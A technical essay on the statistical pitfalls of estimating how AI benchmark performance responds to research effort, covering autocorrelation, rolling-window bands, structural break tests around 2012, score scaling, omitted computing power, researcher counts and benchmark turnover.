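Corrections for autocorrelation require an estimate of it, and ten points are too few for a good one. When the true correlation is 0.6, the correlation in the residuals of a ten-year window averages only about 0.14. A correction based on that figure would widen the intervals by 15 percent, when they need to be almost twice as wide. *Structural Breaks*, a set of 2012 lecture slides by the econometrician Bruce Hansen, gives formulas for correlated errors but warns that one of the best small-sample remedies for break tests requires uncorrelated errors. In *Simultaneous Inference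 for Time Series Functional Linear Regression* (2022), simulated confidence bands become less reliable under stronger correlation even with 400 observations, and the paper describes this as a weakness of all the usual corrections.

In the extreme case, each year's shock, whether a breakthrough or a disappointment, shifts performance permanently. The best estimate of the elasticity is then total performance growth divided by total effort growth. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of s, the estimate's standard error is (s/g)/√(n − 1). With s at 0.2 and g at 0.1, that is 0.67 for a ten-year window and 0.37 for a thirty-year window. The thirty-year figure is almost nine times as large as the one in the table. Lengthening the window still reduces the standard error, but much more slowly.

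### Overlapping windows

Forty years of data give thirty-one ten-year windows, but at most four of them don't overlap. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) points out that neighbouring windows share observations, so their estimates are correlated, and more strongly in longer windows. With steady effort growth and independent errors, the correlation between neighbouring estimates from n-year windows is 1 − 3/n, which is 0.4 for five-year windows, 0.7 for ten-year and 0.9 for thirty-year ones. The overlap alone would produce a smooth line on the plot, so a smooth line is no evidence that the elasticity changed smoothly.

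Overlap between windows also makes a single unusual year look like a trend. Suppose the true elasticity is constant, but performance in one year is 0.4 above its trend on the log scale, or two standard deviations. When that year enters a ten-year window, it is the last point on the fitted line and tilts it upwards, raising the estimated elasticity by 0.22. As the window moves forward, the year shifts towards the start of the line and tilts it downwards, lowering the estimate by 0.22 when it is the oldest year in the window. The estimate recovers once the year drops out.

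So one lucky year produces a sudden jump followed by nine years of steady decline, which is easy to mistake for a breakthrough followed by diminishing returns.

### Bands for the whole path

The intervals on the plot are pointwise, like the band around the trend interaction. Judging whether the elasticity ever changed requires a simultaneous band, which has a 95 percent probability of covering the true values in all windows at once.

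Cai and Juhl (2023), in *The distribution of rolling regression estimators*, simulated data with a constant true slope of 2 and ran moving regressions with a window of one fifth of the sample. The usual 95 percent intervals all contained the true slope in only 19 percent of samples with 200 observations and 27 percent of samples with 600.

Cai and Juhl calculate how much wider the intervals should be. For a window that covers a quarter of the sample, such as ten years out of forty, they replace 1.96 standard errors with 3.17. The multiplier is 3.50 for a window that covers a tenth of the sample and 2.83 for one that covers half. In the simulation with a constant slope, these multipliers raised coverage to between 84 and 95 percent. The 84 percent figure came from windows of 40 observations, four times as many as a decade of yearly data provides.

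*Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) compares the more exact "sup-t" bands with the simpler Bonferroni method. Bonferroni divides the permitted 5 percent error rate equally among the windows, so with 31 windows, each interval may miss the true value only 0.16 percent of the time. For ten-year windows, using the t distribution, each interval must then extend 4.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 2.31, which widens the band from ±0.51 to ±1.03.

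A third option is to simulate many artificial records that resemble the real one, including in their autocorrelation, and compute a path of estimates from each. The intervals are then widened until 95 percent of the simulated paths lie entirely inside them. *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends* (2018) applies this method to estimated trends. The method accounts for the overlap between windows, but the intervals are only as reliable as the model that generated the artificial records.

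We can reject a constant elasticity at the 5 percent level if no horizontal line fits inside the simultaneous confidence band along its full length. With a band of ±1.03, the highest and lowest of the 31 estimates would have to differ by more than 2.06.

A more direct test exists. Chu, Hornik and Kuan (1992), in *A Moving-Estimates Test for Parameter Stability and its Boundary-Crossing Probability*, compare every moving estimate with the estimate from the full sample and take the largest gap. They derive critical values that allow for the search over all the windows. Applied to an average, with a window of half the sample, the test rejects stability at the 5 percent level when

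(window length / (σ × √T)) × largest gap > 1.51

where T is the number of observations and σ their standard deviation. One could apply this to forty yearly ratios of performance growth to effort growth, if these were independent. The average in some twenty-year window would have to differ from the forty-year average by about 0.48 standard deviations of the yearly ratio. In simulations, the test was more powerful than its competitors when a parameter changed twice, as it would if an AI winter lowered the elasticity for a while.

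None of these methods corrects for bias. In another of Cai and Juhl's simulations, each observation depended on a rising trend but not on the previous observation. The regression left out the trend and estimated the effect of the previous observation, whose true value was zero. Even with the wider multipliers, the bands covered the true path in only 33 percent of samples with 200 observations. With 600 observations, coverage fell to 6 percent because the bands had narrowed around the wrong value.

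### Many benchmarks with the same shocks

Averaging over benchmarks reduces the noise that is specific to each benchmark, but not the yearly shocks that they share. If any two benchmarks have errors with a correlation of c, the noise in an average of m benchmarks has a standard deviation of

s × √(c + (1 − c)/m)

With 50 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a ten-year slope falls from 0.22 to 0.16. Treating the benchmarks as independent would give 0.03, about five times too small. More benchmarks would hardly help, since the standard error cannot fall below 0.155 at this correlation.

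Several series can still help locate a change they share. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews methods that estimate a common break date in a system of regressions, with substantial gains in precision, and tests of whether breaks in different series happened at the same time. One application concerns changes around 1960 in the trends of global temperature and radiative forcing, the energy imbalance that drives warming. The same approach could test whether the elasticity changed in the same year for image recognition and for games, provided the model allows for shared errors.

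### Choosing the window

According to Chu and colleagues, a long window gives precise estimates but mixes data from before and after a change, while a short one separates the two periods but produces estimates that fluctuate so much that random variation can look like instability. They suggest a window of half the sample as a natural compromise. For a forty-year record, that window would be twenty years long, too long to resolve changes that happened within a decade.

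Forecasters want the current elasticity and care less about its history. Hansen describes a result by the economists Pesaran and Timmermann that the best window for forecasting after a single break includes all the years since the break and some from before it. The older years add some bias but reduce the variance. Even a forecaster who is certain that deep learning changed the elasticity might therefore do better by keeping some data from before the change.

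Researchers should choose the window length before plotting the estimates. Someone who tries windows of 5, 8, 10 and 15 years and presents the one with the clearest pattern has run four tests but reported only one, and the usual confidence intervals don't adjust for this. Reporting results for several lengths is safer. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* does this for the length of its time periods, and reports an elasticity to human capital in object detection of 0.42 with 6-month periods, 0.32 with 12-month periods and 0.38 with 18-month periods.

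Choosing which windows to compare causes the same trouble. If the elasticity never changed, the highest and lowest of four separate ten-year estimates would still differ by 0.45 on average, given the noise assumed above. A record with a constant elasticity of 0.8 could easily produce an estimate of 0.6 for one decade and 1.05 for another. The threshold of 0.66 applies to two decades that the analyst picked in advance, but for the highest and lowest of four it is about 0.84.

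### Overlapping intervals and stability

Two estimates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so overlap does not show that the elasticity stayed the same, though many readers assume it does. Two intervals of ±0.51 from ten-year windows overlap until the estimates are 1.02 apart, but the difference is already significant at 0.66.

As with the trend interaction, an insignificant difference between windows is not evidence that the elasticity is stable. If the estimates are 1.0 for one decade and 0.6 for another, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.06 to a rise of 0.26.

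A claim of stability requires naming a change too small to matter and showing that the data exclude anything larger. If a change of 0.2 in either direction is unimportant, the standard procedure, an equivalence test, is to check whether the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. For two ten-year windows, this interval is ±0.54, so the test cannot establish stability even if the two estimates are identical. For two twenty-year windows it is ±0.185, so the estimates would have to agree to within about 0.015.

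### Testing for a break in 2012

A break test asks whether the coefficients changed at a particular moment. In AI the obvious candidate is 2012, when AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew much of the field towards deep learning. The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. With yearly data from 1986 to 2025, it works as follows:

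1. Fit one line to all forty years and add up the squared errors. Call the total S₀.
2. Fit one line to 1986–2011 and another to 2012–2025, and add up the squared errors from both. Call this total S₁.
3. Compute F = ((S₀ − S₁)/2) / (S₁/36). The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and the 36 is forty years minus the four coefficients in the two lines.
4. Reject stability at the 5 percent level if F is above 3.26.

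This version tests the constant and the slope together, which makes it a poor test of the elasticity. If deep learning raised performance once by 50 percent without changing the elasticity, the test would usually reject stability. A better version lets the constant change and tests only the slope.

With the noise and effort growth assumed above, the slope's standard error is 0.05 before 2012 and 0.13 from 2012 on, so the standard error of the difference is 0.14. The estimated elasticity would have to change by about 0.29 to be significant, and the test would have 80 percent power to detect a true change of about 0.41. If errors had a correlation of 0.6 from year to year, both thresholds would roughly double. Douglas and Verstyuk find that many measures of AI progress grew at roughly constant rates over long periods. This is evidence against a very large break, but it is weak evidence against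 a change of 0.3, which would alter performance growth by only three percentage points a year.

The Chow test also requires a break date chosen without looking at the data. Researchers single out 2012 because they have seen what happened to the scores, so the test's critical values are too low.

The test for an unknown date avoids this by computing the statistic for every possible break date and keeping the largest value. Andrews (1993) derived the distribution of that largest value in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*. The distribution is nonstandard because the break date has no meaning if there was no break. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) calls the resulting critical values "more 'honest'", since they allow for the search. For a single coefficient at the 1 percent level, Hansen gives a critical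 value of 12.16, compared with 6.63 for a known date. In the example, a break in 2012 would have to change the elasticity by 0.50 instead of 0.37 to be significant at that level. Andrews also covers searches restricted to an interval. An analyst could search only from 2009 to 2015 and use a lower critical value, provided the reasons for those limits did not come from the scores themselves.

A significant result would show that the elasticity changed, but not that it changed suddenly. Andrews proves that the test has some power against every kind of instability, including slow drift. A significant result also would not establish when a break happened. For example, Hansen estimates a break in a model of US economic growth at the end of 1980. One method gives a 90 percent interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gives 1981 to 2011, which does not contain the estimate.

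Small samples make false alarms more likely. In the same example, with about fifty years of quarterly data and seven coefficients, the standard calculation gives a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. When Hansen keeps the explanatory variables fixed, simulates new errors and recomputes the test many times, the p-value rises to 0.106 and the break is no longer significant. This method also remains valid when the explanatory variables themselves have breaks, which matters here because research effort may have started to grow faster around 2012. However, it requires errors that are independent from year to year.

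The usual critical values also assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, whereas research effort has grown for decades. Casini and Perron describe extensions to trending data and warn that the test can reject stability when nothing changed, if two series wander over time without a lasting link between them. When effort grows steadily, a change in the elasticity is simply a change in the slope of a trend, for which they recommend a test by Perron and Yabu. That test works whether shocks are temporary or permanent, so there is no need to determine which they are from forty observations.

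A test for a single break may also fail to detect a pair of breaks. If the elasticity fell during an AI winter and later returned to its old value, the periods before and after any single date might look similar. Casini and Perron therefore favour tests that allow for up to about five breaks, which lose little power when there is only one.

Hansen recommends leaving out break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, because a break there would leave too few years on one side to estimate a separate slope. In a record from 1986 to 2025, this leaves breaks between 1991 and 2019. The test can therefore cover the arrival of deep learning but not the years of large language models after 2020, which matter most for a forecast.

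## Why the estimate can move when the true elasticity does not

A longer record reduces sampling error but not errors that push the estimate in one direction. If the size of such an error changes over the years, the estimated elasticity drifts even when the true one stays the same. The estimates in this section's invented examples move even though the data contain no noise.

### The scale of the score

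Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises from 50 to 55 percent in one period and from 90 to 95 percent in a later one, while research effort grows by 20 percent each time. The log of accuracy rises by 0.095 and then by 0.054. Dividing each gain by the log of 1.2 (0.18) shows the elasticity falling from 0.52 to 0.30. But we could just as well measure performance by the odds, meaning the number of right answers per wrong one. The odds rise from 1 to 1.22 in the first period and from 9 to 19 in the second, which are log gains of 0.20 and 0.75, so the elasticity rises from 1.1 to 4.1.

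Accuracy and the odds of a correct answer give different elasticities, and both are correct. The elasticity of accuracy equals the elasticity of the odds multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. If the elasticity of the odds stays at 1, the elasticity of accuracy is 0.5 at a score of 50 percent, 0.1 at 90 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. A regression on log accuracy will therefore show diminishing returns on almost any benchmark that models come close to solving. Using the odds removes the ceiling but gives enormous weight to the last few questions.

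The ceiling is often below 100 percent because some reference answers are wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an error rate of 43 percent for the lower three tiers in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If the highest possible score is 57 percent, a rise from 40 to 50 percent is a log-odds gain of 1.11, compared with 0.41 if the ceiling were 100 percent. Epoch AI rescales scores to correct for known errors and sets the score expected from random guessing to zero, but this can't correct for errors that nobody has noticed.

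Near a benchmark's ceiling, extra research can't show up in the scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores bunch together well below that level, they call it stagnation, which a new method might end. An estimated elasticity near zero is therefore an artefact on a saturated benchmark but may be real on a stagnant one.

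Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 scored high or very high on its saturation index. The index doesn't separate saturation from stagnation, and it has a loose standard for saturation. It treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32, so when the five leading models score near 90 percent, the test counts as highly saturated if their scores are within about 5 points of each other. With the ordinary standard error, they would have to be within 1 point.

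Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other, cause the opposite problem. They are already logarithmic, since a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. Taking the logarithm again counts a rise from 2000 to 2100 as 0.049 but a rise from 3000 to 3100 as 0.033, so steady progress looks like a falling elasticity. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues instead convert a gain of ΔE points into an efficiency factor of exp(ΔE/143), so 100 points count as a doubling of efficiency. This works if a doubling adds the same number of points at every level of play. If it added only 50 points among very strong programs, which draw most of their games, the formula would halve their measured progress.

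Some indices stitch many benchmarks together so that the record can outlast any one of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. Models that took several of the same tests link the benchmarks to each other.

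The zero point and unit of C are arbitrary, so the logarithm of the index is meaningless. Epoch AI currently sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. On this scale, the first and second halves of the gap between the two models are log gains of 0.074 and 0.069. If Epoch AI had chosen scores of 30 and 50 instead, the gains would be 0.29 and 0.22, a much steeper decline. It makes more sense to treat the index itself as the logarithm of performance. The unit then affects the level of the elasticity but not the ratio between its values in two periods.

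That ratio is meaningful only if a ten-point gain is the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says it should be, in theory, but the spacing comes from the assumed S-curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the fit was just as good (an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864), so we can't determine from the scores alone which spacing is right.

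The best remedy is to use the technology level as the output. This measure compares the computation needed to reach the same score at two dates, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the score. It still depends on which score is chosen. Ho and colleagues looked at ten bands of capability and found that the training computation needed to stay within a band fell by a factor of 2 a year in some and 400 in another. They consider these figures unreliable, but the figures show how a record that uses an easy threshold for early years and a hard one for later years could produce almost any drift in the estimate.

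The choice of output matters just as much. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, existing estimates of r for AI research use the efficiency of training models, although the efficiency of running them corresponds more directly to the number of automated researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates returns of 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency on tasks AI can already do, and 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) for capability, which is based on the share of research tasks AI can do at all. The intervals are wide, but splicing an efficiency series onto a capability series could make returns appear to triple.

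### Computing power left out

Suppose performance depends on both research effort and computing power, C:

ln A = 0.5 ln R + 0.2 ln C

A regression on effort alone attributes the gains from both effort and computing power to effort. If computing power grows k times as fast as effort, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.2k, where 0.5 is the true elasticity to effort and 0.2 is the elasticity to computing power. The estimate is 1.1 when k is 3 and 1.9 when k is 7. If k rose from 3 to 7 in some field, returns to research would seem to rise sharply even though the true elasticity stayed at 0.5. If computing power then stopped growing, the estimate would fall to 0.5.

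A constant k biases the level of the estimate but does not make it drift. But we have little reason to expect k to be constant in AI, because chip spending and hiring respond to different things.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* applies this argument to current estimates of r. These estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software research may have come from more chips. The paper concludes that this biases the estimates upward, and that r would be lower if computing power were fixed or growing slowly, which is the case where forecasters want to know whether r is above 1.

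Part of the problem would remain even if we could measure the efficiency of methods perfectly, because some discoveries help more at large scale. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is one of them, and it is worth more because enough chips are available to use it at that scale. Some other omissions bias the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, most estimates of r ignore improvements made after the main training run. The net bias could therefore go either way.

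Using the technology level as the output removes the direct effect of bigger training runs, but not the effect of the computation that researchers use for experiments, which speeds up the discovery of better methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats this research computation and cognitive labour as separate inputs. Because computing power and effort have grown together, adding ln C to the regression to control for computation runs into the same problem as adding a time trend.

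Ho and colleagues get around this by comparing models of different sizes that a company trained with the same methods and data. Any difference in capability within such a family should be due to computation. Having estimated the effect of computation there, they subtract it from the progress of all frontier models and attribute the rest to better methods. The three families with enough data, all from Meta, give different answers:

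| Family | Capability gained per unit of log computation | Implied yearly efficiency gain | Same gain in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 1.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 3.0 |

For a given growth rate of effort, the estimated elasticity is proportional to the value in the last column, so it could more than double depending on which family the correction is based on. Ho and colleagues can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. The correction also changes over time if newer methods make better use of large training runs.

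### Who counts as a researcher

If the output is the strength of chess programs, effort could mean the few people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow much faster in a young field because they start from a lower base. For computer vision, they count people whose papers a database labels as both computer vision and deep learning, a combination that was rare before 2012.

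Suppose a field has 100 specialists, growing 30 percent a year, and neighbouring fields have 900 researchers, growing 5 percent a year, with both rates continuously compounded. The true elasticity is 1. In one version, the neighbours' ideas matter as much as the specialists', but the analyst counts only specialists. In the other, the neighbours contribute nothing, but the analyst counts everyone.

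| Year | Growth in specialists | Growth in everyone | Estimate if neighbours matter but go uncounted | Estimate if neighbours don't matter but are in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7.5% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 30% | 19.4% | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 30% | 28.6% | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The narrow count makes the elasticity appear to rise almost fourfold, and the broad count makes it appear to fall by about as much. Both estimates approach the true elasticity as specialists come to dominate the total. The error would not make the estimates drift if the groups grew at the same rate.

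Measuring research effort by spending instead of headcount creates other problems. Dividing spending by wages corrects for higher pay, but, as Erdil and colleagues note, the next person hired may be less productive than the average one. If a hiring boom brings in weaker researchers, real effort grows more slowly than measured effort, and the elasticity appears to fall.

Headcounts also leave out the research that AI systems do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers, which was reasonable when AI contributed little. Suppose the headcount grows 30 percent a year, the true elasticity is 1, and AI tools improve over two years until they multiply the whole staff's output by 1.5. Effective effort then grows 50 percent a year over that period, and the estimated elasticity rises to 1.67. The estimate returns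 to 1 if the tools stop improving.

A multiplier of 1.5 is not an extreme assumption. In Tadepalli's model, tasks that AI can't do slow down the rest of the research. Given his value for how easily one task can replace another, AI must be able to do at least 15 percent of research tasks to reach that multiplier. AI now does a growing share of the work in frontier laboratories, so any recent rise in an elasticity estimated from headcounts is suspect.

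*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes to the other extreme, putting the growth of AI research effort at 25-fold a year or more. It multiplies a tenfold yearly increase in effective training computation by a 2.5-fold increase in the computation available for running models. This measures the work that AI systems could supply, which may be far more than laboratories use in research. It also counts the output as part of the input, because effective computation is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency triples every year, the estimated elasticity is ln 3/ln 25, or 0.34. The estimate would be below 1 for any rate of progress, as long as hardware was growing too.

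A better measure would count only the inputs that laboratories use for research, and weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. If staff numbers grow 30 percent a year, computing power grows 150 percent, and each takes half of the research budget, combined effort grows 90 percent. It grows 60 percent if the staff share is three quarters, and 120 percent if the staff share is one quarter. The estimated elasticity can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on how the budget is split. Cunningham and colleagues list these budget shares among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve by publishing data.

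They also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces. Even that share would be hard to convert into effort. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. Ten improvements from such an agent may replace less human work than one from a senior researcher.

Erdil and colleagues consider it too optimistic to try several measures of effort and keep the one that best explains progress, because often no measure predicts progress significantly better than leaving effort out altogether. Even with 66 years of data on the US economy, a test of whether research effort mattered at all gave a p-value of 0.13. A more modest approach is to report results for both a narrow and a broad count of people. If the estimated elasticity falls with one count and rises with the other, the drift probably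 comes from how people are counted. Agreement between them is less informative, because neither count includes AI labour.

### When effort speeds up

The ratio of growth rates equals r only in balanced growth. After a large change in the growth of effort, the ratio can be misleading for decades.

Take the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r is 2, and let effort grow 5 percent a year. The technology level grows 10 percent a year. Then a boom begins, and effort grows 20 percent a year from that moment on. The number of researchers is the same on the first day of the boom as on the day before, so the technology level still grows 10 percent a year. The ratio falls at once from 2 to 0.5. It recovers according to

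ratio = 2 / (1 + 3 × e^(−0.2t))

where t is the number of years since the boom began.

| Years into the boom | Growth of technology level per year | Ratio to growth of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 28% | 1.42 |
| 15 | 35% | 1.74 |
| 20 | 38% | 1.90 |

The ratio passes 1 after about five and a half years. Comparing total growth over successive decades would give 2.0 for the decade before the boom, 0.95 for the first decade of the boom and 1.71 for the second. Research would seem to have suddenly become much less productive and then mostly recovered, although no parameter changed.

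A funding cut has the opposite effect, and one that lasts longer. If the growth of effort drops from 20 to 5 percent after a long boom, the ratio rises from 2 to 8. It is still 3.7 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. Research could therefore seem unusually productive during an AI winter, because earlier effort is still driving progress while new effort is growing slowly.

Stockfish may be a real example. Erdil and colleagues get an estimate of 2.4 by dividing growth rates but only 0.83 by fitting the Jones law. Given their estimate of 0.39 for λ and effort growth of 23 percent a year, any initial gap would take nearly eight years to halve, and the data cover only eleven years.

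The remedy is to fit the law itself and not a ratio of growth rates. Solving the equation, Erdil and colleagues show that between any two dates

increase in A^β = β × θ × (sum of R^λ over the period)

In the example, this means that the square root of the technology level rises in proportion to cumulative research effort, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line with the same slope before and after the boom. If the slope changes, something other than the growth of effort must have changed.

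The boom helps with estimation because the speed of the adjustment depends on λ, which can't be estimated from steady growth. But drawing the line requires λ and β, and these usually come from the same record. A wrong β bends the line, as would a real change in the parameters. The law has three parameters, so even data without noise must include the technology level on at least four dates. The law itself is also in question, since *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in this example.

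### Delays and changing benchmarks

The Jones law assumes that research pays off immediately, but new staff need time to learn, experiments need time to run, and a frontier training run can take three months or more. A fixed delay does not bias the estimated elasticity if effort grows at a constant percentage rate, because effort two years ago, for example, is then a constant fraction of effort today.

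The estimate becomes misleading when the growth rate of effort changes. Suppose performance is proportional to effort two years earlier, so the true elasticity is 1, and the growth of effort jumps from 5 to 20 percent a year. For the next two years, performance still grows 5 percent a year, so the estimated elasticity is 0.25. Over the first five years after the jump, the estimate averages 0.7.

The standard fix is to use effort from one, two or three years earlier and see which fits best. When effort grows smoothly, these lagged series are nearly proportional to each other and fit about equally well, so it is easy to choose the delay that gives the most interesting drift. Using a single delay is also wrong if the true delay changes. If the delay shrinks steadily from three years to one over a decade in which effort grows 10 percent a year, the effort behind current results grows 12 percent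 a year. A regression on current effort then gives an elasticity of 1.2 when the true elasticity is 1.

Changes in the set of benchmarks can cause larger shifts. Suppose the elasticity is always 0.4 for games and always 1.2 for language tasks. If games make up 80 percent of the benchmarks early in the record and 20 percent at the end, with language tasks making up the rest, the average elasticity rises from 0.56 to 1.04. A separate constant for each benchmark, the usual way of combining scores, doesn't prevent this. Each benchmark also needs its own slope, which requires a long record for each.

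People also drop benchmarks that models have solved and write new ones that are hard but not impossible for current models. As Epoch AI explains, some benchmarks have steep curves, on which a little extra capability raises the score a lot, while others have shallow curves and distinguish between models over a wider range of capability. If newer benchmarks are steeper, raw scores will rise faster per unit of effort even if nothing about research has changed.

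A stitched index estimates the steepness of each benchmark and so should correct for this, but only if the assumed S-curve is right. In Ho and colleagues' index, frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If effort grew steadily, the estimated elasticity would nearly double. But more than half of the benchmarks date from 2024 or 2025, and many of the new ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks, where the reasoning models of that period were strongest, so the change in tests could explain part of the acceleration. Their detection method also produced false positives, finding an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

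A model's score may also change when new test results for other models are added, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. Researchers can guard against this by saving each version of the index and checking whether the drift appears in all of them. They can also leave out benchmarks at random, as Ho and colleagues did 100 times. The growth rate of capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 percent of those runs, so the overall trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark. This check can't detect a bias that most of the new benchmarks share.

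Using the same benchmarks throughout avoids turnover but makes the ceiling a problem, since few tests can separate the models of 2015 from one another and also do so for those of 2026. Stitching doesn't yet solve this for long histories. Epoch AI excludes models released before 2023 because too few of them were scored on the same tests. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse earlier results to their own data, estimated capability growth fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

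## What decades of benchmark records show

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trend-interaction or moving-window estimate of the elasticity of AI performance to research effort over several decades. Existing long-run studies address the question only indirectly, because they hold the elasticity fixed, measure research productivity instead, or cover too few years.

Some recent work uses similar methods. Mertens and colleagues let the slope on training computation, rather than research effort, change between periods, and their data cover two and a half years. Tadepalli divides average efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by average effort growth of 0.86, which gives a single value of r and doesn't show how it changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues also treat returns to research as a single ratio of two growth rates.

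*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* re-estimates its model on parts of the record, but it estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computation, rather than the elasticity to research effort. Restricting the data to 2020 and later leaves 16 observations, each for one company in one year, and gives 1.49 in one version of the model and −0.77 in another. Leaving out 2024 instead gives 2.64 and −0.13. Negative values make no economic sense, though neither is clearly different from zero, and the first version's estimate changes by more than 1 depending on which years are included. An elasticity to research effort estimated from such a short record would probably be just as unstable.

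### Few results per benchmark

Most AI benchmarks have too few results for moving-window estimates. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected state-of-the-art results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark scores. They found 1,552 improvements across 435 benchmarks, with an average of 3.6 per benchmark and a maximum of 13. Three or four improvements are enough to fit a line to the scores but too few to tell whether its slope changed.

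Erdil and Sevilla pooled 967 improvements on 254 benchmarks and fitted a model to them, measuring each improvement by the change in the log-odds of an error. Later improvements on a benchmark tend to be smaller, with the size of the t-th improvement roughly proportional to t^(−0.57). On this estimate, the second five improvements add up to about half as much as the first five. About a third of individual improvements differ from the model's prediction by more than a factor of three.

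If improvements came at regular intervals while effort grew steadily, the elasticity measured on a typical benchmark would halve between its first five improvements and its next five. This decline depends on the benchmark's age, not the calendar year, so benchmarks from 2005 and 2015 would both show it. A regression that ignores age would show a falling elasticity in any period when the benchmarks in use were getting older on average, and the fall would stop when researchers switched to new ones.

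Erdil and Sevilla could not determine whether improvements shrink according to a power law, as above, or exponentially. In the long run, the total gain in log-odds would grow without limit under a power law with an exponent of −0.57, but would approach a ceiling under exponential decay.

Erdil and Sevilla also studied speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Their data includes 1,731 world records in 25 categories, with at least 50 in each. Only a few categories show a sudden change from slow to fast progress, and none appears to have two such breaks. They consider this too little data to test a model of trend breaks. AI benchmarks have far less data, with at most 13 improvements.

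Limited benchmark coverage has remained a problem since 2021. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress sped up on three measures, apparently when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but that the main limitation was a shortage of benchmarks spanning a wide enough range of language models. The three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the speed-up may not extend to other tasks. Faster progress would also imply a higher elasticity only if research effort had not sped up as well.

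### More authors but no faster progress

A 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu was an early attempt to compare benchmark progress with research effort. According to What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different people who published on a topic, using the Web of Science database and the preprint server arXiv. In computer vision, which had 56 measures of progress, effort rose about tenfold but progress did not get faster. The results were similar for language processing and for machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items).

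Progress per researcher in computer vision therefore fell about tenfold. As with computer chips, this fall is compatible with a constant elasticity.

A falling elasticity would be more plausible if effort had started growing faster while progress stayed steady. But that pattern could also occur because progress lags behind a hiring boom, or because accuracy scores cannot exceed 100%.

Counting authors can exaggerate the growth of research effort, because the number of authors per paper has risen. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2024 blog post, covers AI papers from 1983 to 2023. It uses data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, on 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent papers from arXiv. Average team size and number of references both rose, and rose faster in the arXiv papers.

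Suppose average team size doubled only because researchers started listing minor contributors as authors. If the number of papers per author stayed the same, a tenfold rise in authors would represent only a fivefold rise in work. Research productivity would have fallen by a factor of five, not ten.

The blog post instead interprets larger teams as a sign that the "burden of knowledge" is increasing. On this theory, researchers have to learn more before they can contribute as a field matures, so they specialise and work in larger teams. This would help explain why β, the rate at which progress gets harder, is above zero, but it would not suggest that β is rising, because a constant burden per advance would also make teams grow steadily. Teams growing at an increasing rate would suggest a falling elasticity. The steeper rise in the arXiv papers might be a sign of this, but those papers start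 in 2012 and come from a different kind of outlet, so we can't separate the effect of the period from that of the outlet.

There are other explanations for the increase. Journals may expect longer reference lists, and researchers under pressure to publish may collaborate more. Similar studies in mathematics and economics looked only at people publishing for the first time, so that the habits of senior academics wouldn't affect the results, but the blog post did not. The data also have gaps. For instance, they include only 48 early papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that began in 1987. Above all, they contain no measure of AI performance, so they can't be used to estimate an elasticity.

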